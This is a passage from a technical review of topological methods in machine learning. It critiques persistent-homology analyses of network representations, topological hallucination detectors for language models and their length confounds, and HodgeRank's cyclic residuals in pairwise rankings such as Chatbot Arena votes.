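| Function | Scale | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 266 | 156 | 9 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
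| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The ReLU network seems to simplify a very complicated shape at scale 1.5, but at 3.5 there is nothing to simplify. The team could choose the scale for the artificial data because they knew its true topology, but nobody knows the true topology of handwritten zeros.

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on the artificial data with smaller samples and found the same rapid fall. Beshkov then measured the change without distances between outputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear map (plus a constant) in each. An algorithm can therefore check whether points in two different regions have exactly the same output. The method glues such points together in the original data and counts the holes that remain. By this measure, the topology changed much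 more gradually. Most of the early fall seems to come from stretching and squeezing, which can make a hole look closed at a fixed scale when the network hasn't closed it.

Beshkov's method has its own bias, however, because it checks only regions that contain data points. It can miss places where the network glues points together, which would make the change look slower than it is. It can also err the other way by counting a match with a point that lies outside the real data. The method requires too much computation for large networks.

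Counting holes also doesn't show how two classes are entangled. Two interlocked rings have the same number of components and loops as two rings lying side by side. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) instead use the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. They proved that a plain ReLU network with three neurons per layer can't separate two linked rings perfectly, however many layers it has. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove this limit because they let the network fold space. For example, |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x), so a skip connection and a ReLU are enough to fold a line in half.

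A fourth dimension removes the obstacle too, because one ring can then slip past the other. The networks that Naitzat and colleagues trained on linked rings had 15 or 25 neurons in each hidden layer, which gave them more than enough dimensions to do this. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so we can infer little about them from an obstacle that stops a network with three neurons per layer, although Ren and Lim extend the theorem to linked shapes of higher dimension.

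### A test of suspected shapes

Persistent homology has been most useful here for confirming shapes that researchers already suspected, and it didn't discover any of the circles or curves in language models described above. It is most likely to help when theory predicts a shape with holes, the shape needs more than three dimensions, and there are enough activations to cover it. The grid-cell torus met all three conditions. The days-of-the-week circle meets only one, and the character-count curve has no holes.

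Some tools for exploring networks leave out loops. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) presents a dashboard that shows how classes form clusters and merge from layer to layer. The dashboard uses only H0, for the sensible reason that a loop describes the shape of one class rather than its separation from the others. But H0 gives the same merges as single-linkage clustering, so the dashboard is valuable for how it displays clusters and links them to labels. The natural baseline would be the same dashboard with another clustering method.

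Few published papers seem to apply persistent homology to the features of sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines the related question of whether the autoencoders recover curved shapes such as these. Testing homology directly as a search tool would take fairly little compute. An experimenter could take the 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, compute a barcode from a few hundred rebuilt activations in each, and rank the clusters by how much longer their longest loop bar is than the longest loop bars from shuffled data.

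The activations would need rescaling first because, as Engels and colleagues point out, the circles vary in size with the strength of the activation. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, and a cone that includes its tip has no loop. After rescaling, the barcodes would have to rank days, months and years higher than 9th, 28th and 15th, or reveal interpretable loops that the original search missed.

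## Do topological summaries of language-model activations detect anything useful?

A detector can work without an explanation of how a model represents a concept, as long as some number tends to differ between, say, true and invented answers. Several groups have therefore tried computing a barcode for each piece of text and training a classifier on it.

Researchers compute these summaries from either a language model's token vectors or its attention weights. At every layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and these vectors form a point cloud. Each attention head also gives each token a set of weights on itself and the earlier tokens, adding up to 1. These weights form a graph, often with a weight of w as an edge of length 1 − w, so that strongly linked tokens lie close together. Researchers then build a filtration from the point cloud or the graph,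 compute H0 and sometimes H1, reduce the bars to a few statistics and pass these to a simple classifier.

Five simpler measures could detect the same things as topological summaries: the model's output probabilities, the length of the text, the average distance between tokens, the length of the minimum spanning tree, and a linear probe (a linear classifier trained directly on the activations).

### How text length gets into a barcode

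A text of T tokens gives T − 1 finite H0 bars, one for each edge of the spanning tree. Suppose every bar has length 1, whatever the text is about.

| Tokens | H0 bars | Total length | Average length | Share of total in the five longest bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 56% |
| 20 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 26% |
| 300 | 299 | 299 | 1 | 1.7% |

A classifier given only the total could separate long texts from short ones perfectly. So could one given only the last column, even though that column seems to describe shape. The average is safer, but it still depends on length because tokens lie closer together as their number grows. In a nine-dimensional cloud, going from 100 tokens to 400 shortens the average bar by about 14%.

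The number of loops can grow even faster. A graph with V nodes, E edges and C components has E − V + C independent loops if no triangles are filled. Keeping the strongest 10% of links among 100 tokens gives 495 edges and at least 396 loops. Doing the same with 200 tokens gives 1,990 edges and at least 1,791 loops.

Answer length is often a clue to hallucination, which is when a model states something false or unsupported. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this on three sets of factual questions. The length of a single answer gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for Mistral-7B, where 0.5 is chance. Eigenscore, a method that compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, also averaged 0.69 for Mistral. Its correlation with length was 0.83 to 0.89, so it may largely have been measuring length. For Llama, perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower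 probability to the words in its answer, scored 0.78, much better than length.

How well length predicts hallucination depends on the task. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.78 overall but 0.45 on targeted questions with short answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) checked for a length effect by dividing texts into four equal groups by length and scoring its detector separately on each. The scores were between 0.955 and 0.980. The topological studies below did not do this check, which makes their results harder to interpret.

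### The dimension of a text

The best-known early result was a method for detecting machine-written text. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues ran samples of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a language model that gives every token a vector. They estimated the dimension of each sample's cloud of vectors as Birdal and colleagues did for training runs, from the slope of a log-log plot of total H0 bar length against the number of points. They then trained a logistic regression to classify texts using only this dimension.

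Human text had an average dimension of about 9 in several alphabetic languages, and generated text was about 1.5 lower. Text length affects this method less than it would affect a total, because the samples were of similar size and the slope doesn't depend on the overall scale.

But the difference in slope is tiny, since a dimension of 9 corresponds to a slope of 0.889 and a dimension of 7.5 to a slope of 0.867. As a subset grows from 40 tokens to 300, the total bar length rises by a factor of 6.0 in the first case and 5.7 in the second. Three hundred points are also very few for estimating the barcode of a nine-dimensional cloud.

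Individual texts therefore overlap more than the averages suggest. With a different estimator, the spread among human texts of one genre was about 1. If human and generated texts both had that spread here, a gap of 1.5 between their averages would still put about 23% of texts on the wrong side of the best cutoff. That estimator also gave higher dimensions, 11.6 for fiction and 12.1 for answers to questions, so a cutoff is valid only for the estimator used to set it.

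The result is best read as a finding about 2023 models. Before use today, a detector would need to be retested on text from current models, including text that another model has paraphrased. Perplexity and average token distance would be the natural baselines.

### Attention and copying

TOHA is a hallucination detector for models that answer from a supplied document. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, describe it as a topological divergence, and prove that it equals the length of a spanning forest. The method sets all distances within the prompt to zero, then finds the cheapest set of edges F that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. With |R| response tokens and an attention weight of w on each edge, the score for one attention head is

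$$s = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{e \in F}(1-w_e)$$

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first puts a weight of 0.9 on a word in the prompt, and the second puts 0.6 on the first token and 0.3 on the prompt. The forest uses the edges of length 0.1 and 0.4, so the score is their average, 0.25. If the tokens' strongest weights were only 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be 0.75, which TOHA treats as a stronger sign of hallucination.

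Bazarova and colleagues use about 100 labelled examples to find the attention heads whose scores best separate hallucinated from supported responses, then average the scores of at most ten of them. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-13B. SelfCheckGPT compares the response with 20 further responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Long answers (MS MARCO) | News summaries (CNN/DM) | Conversation (CoQA) | Reading (SQuAD) | Very short summaries (XSum) |
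|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe, 100 examples | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| TOHA | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

TOHA has the strongest result of any topological hallucination detector. It beats both output-probability measures on all five data sets, and it beats a linear probe trained on the same small amount of data. It also does much better than the length of the full spanning tree, which scored below chance on MS MARCO. The tree is useful because TOHA leaves out the connections within the prompt.

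TOHA's lead shrinks or disappears on newer models. On CoQA, TOHA scored 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.85 for maximum entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.84, against 0.91 for SelfCheckGPT with one extra response and 0.95 with 20. On SQuAD, TOHA kept a clear lead for Llama-3.1-8B but tied with 20-response SelfCheckGPT for Qwen2.5-7B.

The comparisons don't include detectors based on response length or average token distance. Dividing by the number of response tokens removes the crudest effect of length, but a length-only detector would show how much of the effect remains. The linear probe might also do much better with thousands of examples, although it would then lose the advantage of needing few labels.

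A more interesting missing baseline is the strongest attention weight each response token places on any earlier token. Linking each response token to the earlier token it attends to most gives a valid forest, so the average of 1 minus these weights can't be lower than TOHA's score. In the two-token example, the two values are equal. Bazarova and colleagues tested other attention statistics, including the entropy of the weights and the balance of attention between the prompt and the response, and TOHA beat them. If the strongest-weight average performed nearly as well as TOHA, the detector wouldn't need a spanning forest.

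Many of the heads that TOHA selects specialise in copying, meaning they attend to earlier occurrences of the text the model is producing. Averaging the four strongest copying heads, without using labelled hallucinations, gave 0.89 on CoQA for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.90 for the full method. For Mistral-7B, it gave 0.77, compared with 0.89. TOHA therefore seems to work largely by measuring how much of a response the model copied from the document. This is a sensible way to test whether the document supports the response, but it may give a poor score to a correct answer in the model's own words.

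### Loops across layers

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, use loops instead of components. They average the attention heads in each layer, keep the strongest 10% of the links and follow the loops from one layer to the next. Links can disappear between layers, so the graphs aren't nested as they are in an ordinary filtration. Zigzag persistence handles this by inserting the union of each two neighbouring graphs between them:

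$$G_l \subseteq G_l \cup G_{l+1} \supseteq G_{l+1}$$

A loop that survives from layer 5 to layer 12 becomes one bar spanning those layers. The team turns the bars into a persistence image and trains a random forest on it.

The paper's main results come from the best of several random seeds. An appendix gives averages over five seeds, which change some of the conclusions. The table shows AUROCs for the persistence-image version and the best competing method in the paper.

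| Data and model | Best run | Average of five runs | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

HalluZig still did best on FAVA, a set of encyclopedia-style passages, and on TruthfulQA. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, a method based on the eigenvalues of the attention graph did better on average. That method also uses the attention weights, so loops are not the only way to extract the signal from them.

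Samaga and colleagues didn't compare their method with text length, perplexity, average token distance, spanning-tree length or a linear probe. Length is the most serious omission because the number of loops rises steeply with the number of tokens. The classifier also worked when the team trained it on one model's attention and tested it on another's, but a length cue would transfer too. In one ablation, zigzag persistence clearly outperformed separate barcodes for each layer, which favours the topological explanation because those barcodes probably also depend on length. To find out how much of the signal is new, the team could train the same random forest on the number of tokens and the number of loops in each layer.

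### Attention heads as points

An appendix to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports what looks like an even clearer signal. Mason and Anand use attention heads as points, rather than tokens. They write out each head's matrix of weights as one vector, compute the barcode of all the heads in the last 15 layers, and add up the bars.

| Type of question | Total H0 length | Total H1 length |
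|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| True but surprising facts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Plausible fabrications | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Obvious fabrications | 12.4 | 0.3 |

These averages come with no measure of spread and no AUROC, so they don't show how often the method would classify a single answer correctly. The number of heads is fixed, so longer answers don't produce more bars, but they can lengthen the bars because every extra token adds a row to each matrix. If two heads disagree by the same amount on every row, the distance between them grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and an answer four times as long would have bars twice as long. Length alone can't explain the whole table, because it would also lengthen the H1 bars, which are shorter for fabrications. But the categories also differ in topic and wording, so a classifier might only be detecting the type of question.

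Mason and Anand base their main argument on a simpler measure, the entropy of the model's output probabilities. On 200 questions put to each of four models, entropy gave an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for length. Accuracy was 75.8% without any checking. When a reviewer could check only 30% of the answers, accuracy rose to 87.6% if length determined which ones to check and 90.2% if entropy did. In discussing their own topological analysis, they say that "entropy alone suffices".

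Entropy has problems too. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether fabricated answers have higher or lower entropy, and the paper reports that the usual direction reverses for citations. Anyone using entropy would need to check the direction on their own data. A topological measure could be valuable if it worked in such cases, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Questions that need clarification

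Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, try to detect ill-posed questions, which have several readings or lack necessary information, before the model starts to respond. They treat the question's token vectors at one layer as a point cloud, reduce its barcode to seven numbers, and train a logistic regression on them. Three of these describe H0: the average bar length, how evenly the total length is spread among the bars, and the share of it in the five longest. The other four describe the length, evenness and presence of loops.

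The eight models tested had 8 to 70 billion parameters. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. AmbigQA has two classes, clear and ambiguous, and CLAMBER has nine.

| Input to the classifier | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| H0 statistics only | 78.6% | 36.5% |
| H1 statistics only | 66.7% | 25.3% |
| All seven statistics | 78.6% | 39.4% |
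| Seven selected neurons | 75.5% | 36.6% |

On AmbigQA, the loops added nothing, so the result comes from the edge lengths of a spanning tree. On CLAMBER, adding the loops helped all eight models, by 2.9 points on average, but four other geometric statistics, such as the average and variance of the token distances, might have helped just as much.

Question length may explain much of the AmbigQA result. The data set pairs each ambiguous question with a clear version, which usually adds details. If an ambiguous question has 10 tokens and its clear version has 20, the share of the five longest bars falls from 56% to 26% even when all the bars are equal. Jiang and colleagues don't report a classifier based on length. In CLAMBER, the classifier found every question in the category with conflicting in-context examples, for all eight models. Questions that contain examples are probably easy to recognise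 by their length or format.

The comparison with seven neurons matches the number of inputs but not the information in them, since each topological statistic draws on every token and many dimensions, while a neuron is a single dimension out of thousands. The neurons still did better on AmbigQA for three of the eight models, by 5.7 points for Ministral-3-14B. The paper doesn't include a linear probe on the full average activation, which would be a better test, or a baseline using average token distance. The only baseline that uses output probabilities is a prompting method that compares entropy before and after the model rewrites the question, and the topological classifier beat it by a wide margin.

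The paper also gives a theorem that two of the statistics separate clear from ill-posed questions. The proof assumes that the token clouds of ill-posed questions are more spread out, or have longer loops, by a large enough margin. But the points are the tokens of one question, not its possible answers, so there is no obvious reason for a question with two meanings to form two clusters.

Jiang and colleagues then use the seven statistics for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. For each new question, they find training questions with similar barcodes. Some of these had led the model to ask for clarification or abstain, and others to answer directly. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Asked when India conducted the nuclear test at Pokhran, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave a date in 1974.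 The steered model replied that there had been several tests and asked which one the user meant.

Steering produced acceptable responses 51% of the time, averaged over two models and two data sets, against 27% for a method based on the seven neurons. The test covered only questions that the unsteered model had handled badly, so the rate doesn't show whether steering also makes a model question requests that are already clear. The two methods also build their vectors differently, since steering changes the whole activation and the other method changes only the seven neurons. To show that the barcodes contributed to the improvement, an experimenter would have to compare these results with steering whose training questions were chosen at random, or by ordinary similarity of activations, and keep everything else the same.

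### Changes during fine-tuning

Barcodes might also help track a model through training. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations that rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At each checkpoint, they ran the same 750 prompts and took the final token's vector from each. The number of points therefore didn't depend on text length, which avoids the main problem with token clouds.

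The H1 barcode's movement between checkpoints peaked early in training and then fell. In Gemma-3-1B, the peak came near step 20. For 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, movement was more concentrated in the first third of training than it was when the checkpoints were randomly reordered. The H0 barcode's movement had a similar early peak.

The average distance between the points, their total variance and the movement of their centre also showed the early change, so detecting it doesn't require homology. Malhotra and colleagues argue that homology adds something later, because the simpler measures soon returned to their baseline while the H1 barcode kept changing. This may reflect continuing reorganisation, or it may be noise, since the distance between two barcodes adds up the shifts of many bars, whereas small random movements largely cancel in an average. Moving the activations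 at random by the same amount would show how much the barcode changes from noise alone.

The barcodes were not very informative about what the model was learning. During the early peak, the barcodes for the three training goals were indistinguishable. By the end they differed, but mostly in how far they had moved rather than in which direction. In the three models without earlier instruction training, the barcodes changed while refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 2–3%. An engineer could use such a measure to decide which checkpoints to examine, but would need another method to find out what had changed.

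### What laboratories use instead

Anthropic is taking a different approach to monitoring, which is to translate a model's internal activity into text. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team reports that this is proving tractable. Tools that do this are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Mason and Anand cite an earlier example, the activation oracle of Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025), a language model trained to interpret other models' activations.

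A reviewer can use a description in words to decide what to look for, and can compare it with what the model did. A barcode score only ranks responses by how suspicious they are, though that could still be useful as a quick first filter. Bazarova and colleagues found that TOHA takes little more time than computing entropy, but it needs the attention weights, which Mason and Anand note are not always stored.

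The filter would also need a low rate of false alarms. On the FAVA passages, HalluZig caught 30–38% of hallucinations on average while flagging 5% of the sound responses. If 20 out of 1,000 responses contained a hallucination, a filter with a 35% detection rate would catch 7 of them and miss 13, and it would also flag 49 of the 980 sound responses.

None of these topological studies compares its score with a monitor that translates activations into text. The hallucination studies also used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. A direct test would add the TOHA score to an existing monitor of a current model, keep the number of alarms the same, and count how many more hallucinations the combination catches. Repeating the test with response length and output entropy in place of TOHA would show whether the spanning forest is worth computing.

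## What does HodgeRank add to an ordinary ranking?

HodgeRank starts from comparisons, such as match results, votes or judgements about which of two answers is better, rather than the points, images or networks used by the tools so far. Like any rating system, it gives every item a score. It also uses a piece of topology, the Hodge decomposition, to measure how much of the comparison data the scores fail to explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), who introduced HodgeRank in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, call this measurement a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They designed HodgeRank for large data sets in which most people have rated only a few of the items.

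### Scores and leftover cycles

HodgeRank treats each item as a node and each compared pair as an edge. The edge carries a margin Y_ij, the amount by which item i beat item j, and the margin in the other direction is the same number with a minus sign. The method then looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to the margins:

$$\min_s \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\big(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij}\big)^2$$

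The weight w_ij is usually the number of comparisons between i and j. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so by convention the scores sum to zero.

Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 2. The best-fitting scores are 5/3 for A, −1/3 for B and −4/3 for C.

| Pair | Margin | Score difference | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
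| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −2 | −3 | 1 |

Score differences always sum to zero around a loop, but these margins sum to 3. Least squares spreads the excess equally over the three edges, leaving a cycle in which each item beats the next by 1. The energy of a set of margins is the sum of their squares. Here it is 17, with 14 from the scores and 3 from the cycle. These two energies add up to the total because the two parts are orthogonal. The cyclic share is 3/17, or about 18%.

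In this example, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the order is clear and there are no circular preferences. The cyclic part measures how far the margins fail to add up, which is a much weaker inconsistency than rock-paper-scissors.

### Cycles without triangles

Jiang and colleagues split the leftover part again, into a curl component and a harmonic component. The curl of a triangle is the sum of the margins around it, and the curl component consists of cycles around triangles whose three pairs have all met. The harmonic component consists of cycles around longer loops that such triangles don't fill.

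For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 1, but A has never met C and B has never met D. Every item wins once and loses once by the same amount, so all the scores are 0. The energy is 4, and all of it is harmonic because the graph contains no triangles. If we fill in every triangle of comparisons, the number of independent harmonic cycles equals the number of loops counted by H1, the homology from the first section.

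Now suppose A meets C and they tie. The loop splits into two triangles, each with a curl of 2, and the cycle changes from entirely harmonic to entirely curl, even though the first four results haven't changed. Whether a cycle counts as harmonic therefore depends on which pairs have met as well as on who beat whom.

When every pair of items has been compared, the harmonic part is always zero, even if the first, middle and last items form a cycle. This weakens Jiang and colleagues' loose suggestion that if the curl is large and the harmonic part small, the order of neighbouring items is doubtful but the broad order is sound. Dense data come close to this case. In the Netflix film ratings, 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films lacked a viewer who had rated both.

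### When the score is just an average

If all n items have met equally often, the least-squares score has a simple formula:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j Y_{ij}$$

In the first example, A's score is (3 + 2)/3. If the data are voters' complete rankings, with each preference counted as 1 or −1, this scoring gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards points by position. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses HodgeRank as a baseline for turning an AI judge's comparisons into rewards. Each answer's reward is again its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers, so none of these scores requires topology.

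The score also shares a weakness of the Borda count: an item that beats every other item may not come first. Suppose A beats B by 1 and C by 1, while B beats C by 10. The scores are 0.67 for A, 3 for B and −3.67 for C, so B comes first. Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons, would put A first. But finding that order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, whereas solving least squares is routine.

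Least squares is most useful when pairs are missing. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 5 and A never meets C, the average margins are 1, 2 and −5, which put B first because B had an easier opponent. HodgeRank gives scores of 7/3, 4/3 and −11/3 and puts A first. Regression has long offered this advantage over averaging, so HodgeRank's addition is the analysis of the residual. Jiang and colleagues cite Frederick Mosteller's 1951 paper on least squares for paired comparisons.

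### The margin has to be on the right scale

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds of a win equal a difference in scores:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = s_i - s_j$$

where p_ij is the probability that i beats j. Around any loop the scores cancel, so if the margins are log-odds, data that follow the model exactly have no cyclic part. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove the converse too. If the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all the win probabilities.

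The same data can look inconsistent on another scale. Suppose A beats B with odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds. Under the model, A beats C with odds of 81 to 1, so the log-odds add up exactly. But if the margin is the share of wins minus the share of losses, the three margins are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.98, and about 6% of the energy is cyclic. Log-odds, however, become infinite when one side wins every time.

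### How much cycling comes from noise

Ten items form 45 pairs, so a full set of margins is a point in a 45-dimensional space. The scores account for nine of those dimensions, one fewer than the number of items, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the margins. The other 36 dimensions are cycles. Independent noise of equal size on every pair is spread evenly across all directions, so on average 36/45, or 80%, of its energy is cyclic. For n items the average is 1 − 2/n, which is 33% for three items and 98% for a hundred. A raw cyclic share of 80% among ten items is therefore not evidence of circular preferences. The 18% in the first example is below the 33% average for noise, but it doesn't show that those three items have a reliable order.

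A low share isn't always available either. Suppose each pair meets once and the margin is simply 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If A beats B and B beats C, the scores imply that A should beat C by more than 1, but a single win can't record that. Even a perfect order then leaves a cyclic part. The exact share depends on the number T of circular triads, which are sets of three items that each beat one of the others and lose to the other:

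$$\text{cyclic share} = \frac{n-2}{3n} + \frac{16\,T}{n^2(n-1)}$$

| Results for ten items | Circular triads | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent order | 0 | 27% |
| Coin flips, on average | 30 | 80% |
| As circular as possible | 40 | 98% |

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith were already counting circular triads in 1940. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of triads divided by the largest number possible. It averages 0.25 when coin flips decide every comparison among ten items. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use it to check language-model judges because it is easy to compute and assumes no statistical model. They also point out that a consistent judge isn't necessarily reliable. A judge that picks a new random order on every run would score a perfect 1 each time. For complete win-or-lose data, then, even diagnosing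 inconsistency doesn't require the Hodge decomposition. It matters when margins vary in size or pairs are missing.

The cyclic share also depends on how many judgements the analyst collects per pair. Suppose ten items have true scores with no cycles, and the noise in a single judgement has as much energy as the average true margin. With one judgement per pair, the expected energy is half signal and half noise, and 80% of the noise is cyclic, so the cyclic share is about 40%. Averaging nine judgements per pair cuts the noise energy to a ninth, and the share falls to about 8% even though the preferences are the same.

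Noise is the extreme case of a more general result. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, study tournaments in which the competitors' traits are random and determine how they perform. They show that the expected size of the cyclic part depends on how strongly A's performance against B correlates with A's performance against C. If that correlation is ρ, the graph has V items and E pairs, and all margins have the same variance, the expected cyclic energy as a share of the expected total works out as

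$$(1-2\rho)\,\frac{E-V+1}{E}$$

With ten items, the cyclic share is 80% at ρ = 0, the same as for pure noise. It falls to 16% at ρ = 0.4 and to zero at ρ = 0.5, the maximum value of ρ. Allowing more pairs to compete raises the share, because each extra pair adds a possible cycle but no new score.

### Testing for a ranking

Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, propose a way to allow for noise. Their test, SigRank, takes the share of energy that the scores explain and compares it with what random directions would give:

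1. Fit the scores and compute the explained share.
2. Keep the graph, the weights and the sizes of all the margins, but flip a fair coin for the direction of each one.
3. Recompute the explained share, and repeat many times.
4. Report how often the random directions do at least as well as the real ones.

In the first example, with margins of 3, 2 and 2, the scores explain 14/17 of the energy. Six of the eight possible ways to assign directions to these margins let the scores explain at least that much, so the p-value is 0.75. Three comparisons could never give a p-value below 0.25, however consistent they were. Luo and Liu consider groups of three items, each with a clear order, where one item belongs to every group. One group gives a p-value of 0.75, but eleven together give 0.042.

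SigRank makes fewer assumptions than a standard Bradley-Terry test of whether all scores are equal, but it has less power. Luo and Liu simulated 18 items and 54 pairs, with nine judgements per pair. When the judgements were independent, both tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. At one moderate signal strength, the Bradley-Terry test detected the ranking in 70% of data sets and SigRank in 52%. When judgements of the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, as might happen if the same people voted repeatedly, the Bradley-Terry test's false-alarm rate rose to 59%, while SigRank's stayed at 5% and its detection rate fell to 29%.

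Luo and Liu also applied the test to 22,998 human votes between 20 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The votes came in 20 languages. Across 24 tests on various groups of models and languages, SigRank detected a ranking in 13 and didn't in ten, and one had too few comparisons to reach significance. Two of the groups illustrate why the comparison with noise matters:

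| | LLaMA group | Pythia group |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 2 |
| Votes | 2,684 | 164 |
| Explained share | 79.8% | 75.8% |
| Expected from random directions | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| SigRank detects a ranking | Yes | No |
| Bradley-Terry test detects a ranking | Yes | Yes |

The explained shares are nearly the same, but only the first is surprising. In the Pythia group, one model won 109 of the 164 votes. Bradley-Terry treats each vote as independent evidence, while SigRank uses one margin per language, and only seven of the nine languages had a winner. With two models, the "cycles" are disagreements between languages. When Luo and Liu gave every language equal weight, the explained share fell to 7%. The pooled result may well be right for the people who voted, but it is poor evidence that one model is better in every language.

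SigRank therefore guards against reading a ranking into noise. It doesn't test whether the leftover cycles are real, and a data set can have both a strong ranking and real cycles. To show that the cycles exceed noise, an analyst needs a lack-of-fit test, which usually requires repeated comparisons of each pair to estimate the noise level. Even when a ranking is significant, its top place can depend on a small share of the judgements. In the English votes, where SigRank detected a ranking, removing 139 of 20,670 judgements was enough to replace GPT-4 at the top with Claude Instant.

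### Films, universities and videos

Jiang and colleagues' original applications were demonstrations rather than controlled tests. In the first, they ranked six Netflix films whose average ratings had drifted over 74 months. To reduce the effect of drift, they compared each pair of films using only ratings from viewers who had rated both in the same month. They judged the results against scores from a film-review site. Ranking by average rating put four of the 15 pairs in the opposite order from the review scores. HodgeRank put three in the opposite order when the margins were differences in win rates, and two when they were differences in stars.

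Six films are too few to establish an advantage, and any improvement may come from pairing the ratings by viewer and month. The cyclic share also wasn't a good guide to accuracy here. It was higher for stars (0.77) than for win rates (0.30), yet stars gave an order closer to the reviews. The paper reports a share of 1.15 for a third version, which is impossible under its own definition, so all three figures should be treated with caution.

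The team also used curl to flag the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* as untrustworthy, because the curl around two triangles was about four times the gap between the films' scores. But that ratio is large whenever two items are nearly tied. In the win-rate version, the films scored 0.107 and 0.111, which already shows that their order is doubtful.

A second application used exchange rates among seven currencies. The logarithms of the rates had no curl, which means that nobody could profit by trading one currency for a second, the second for a third, and the third back for the first. This is expected, because all the rates came from one online converter.

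The third application ranked 107 British universities by the links between their websites and compared the results with official research scores. Basic HodgeRank disagreed with the research scores on 13.6% of pairs of universities, more than any other method tested. Counting incoming links disagreed on 9.9%, and PageRank, Google's original method, on 9.7%. A version of HodgeRank that used two-step paths between sites disagreed on 9.75%.

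Researchers put HodgeRank to more practical use in crowdsourced tests of video quality from 2011 on, according to the references in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (2015). A hundred videos form 4,950 pairs, far too many for one person to judge. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (2014) explains that randomly chosen pairs suit a crowd whose members come and go, because HodgeRank can combine incomplete and uneven contributions. This reduces the number of judgements the test needs, but so do Bradley-Terry and other models that fit scores to incomplete comparisons, so it isn't a reason to prefer HodgeRank over them.

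The residual is harder to use. *On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos* (2018) reports a total inconsistency of 67% and finds that people agreed easily about videos of very different quality but not about similar ones. If raters compared every pair of six videos equally often and chose by coin flip, the inconsistency would also average 67%, and it would be higher with more videos. A simple score model also predicts that people will agree less about similar videos, even without any cycles.

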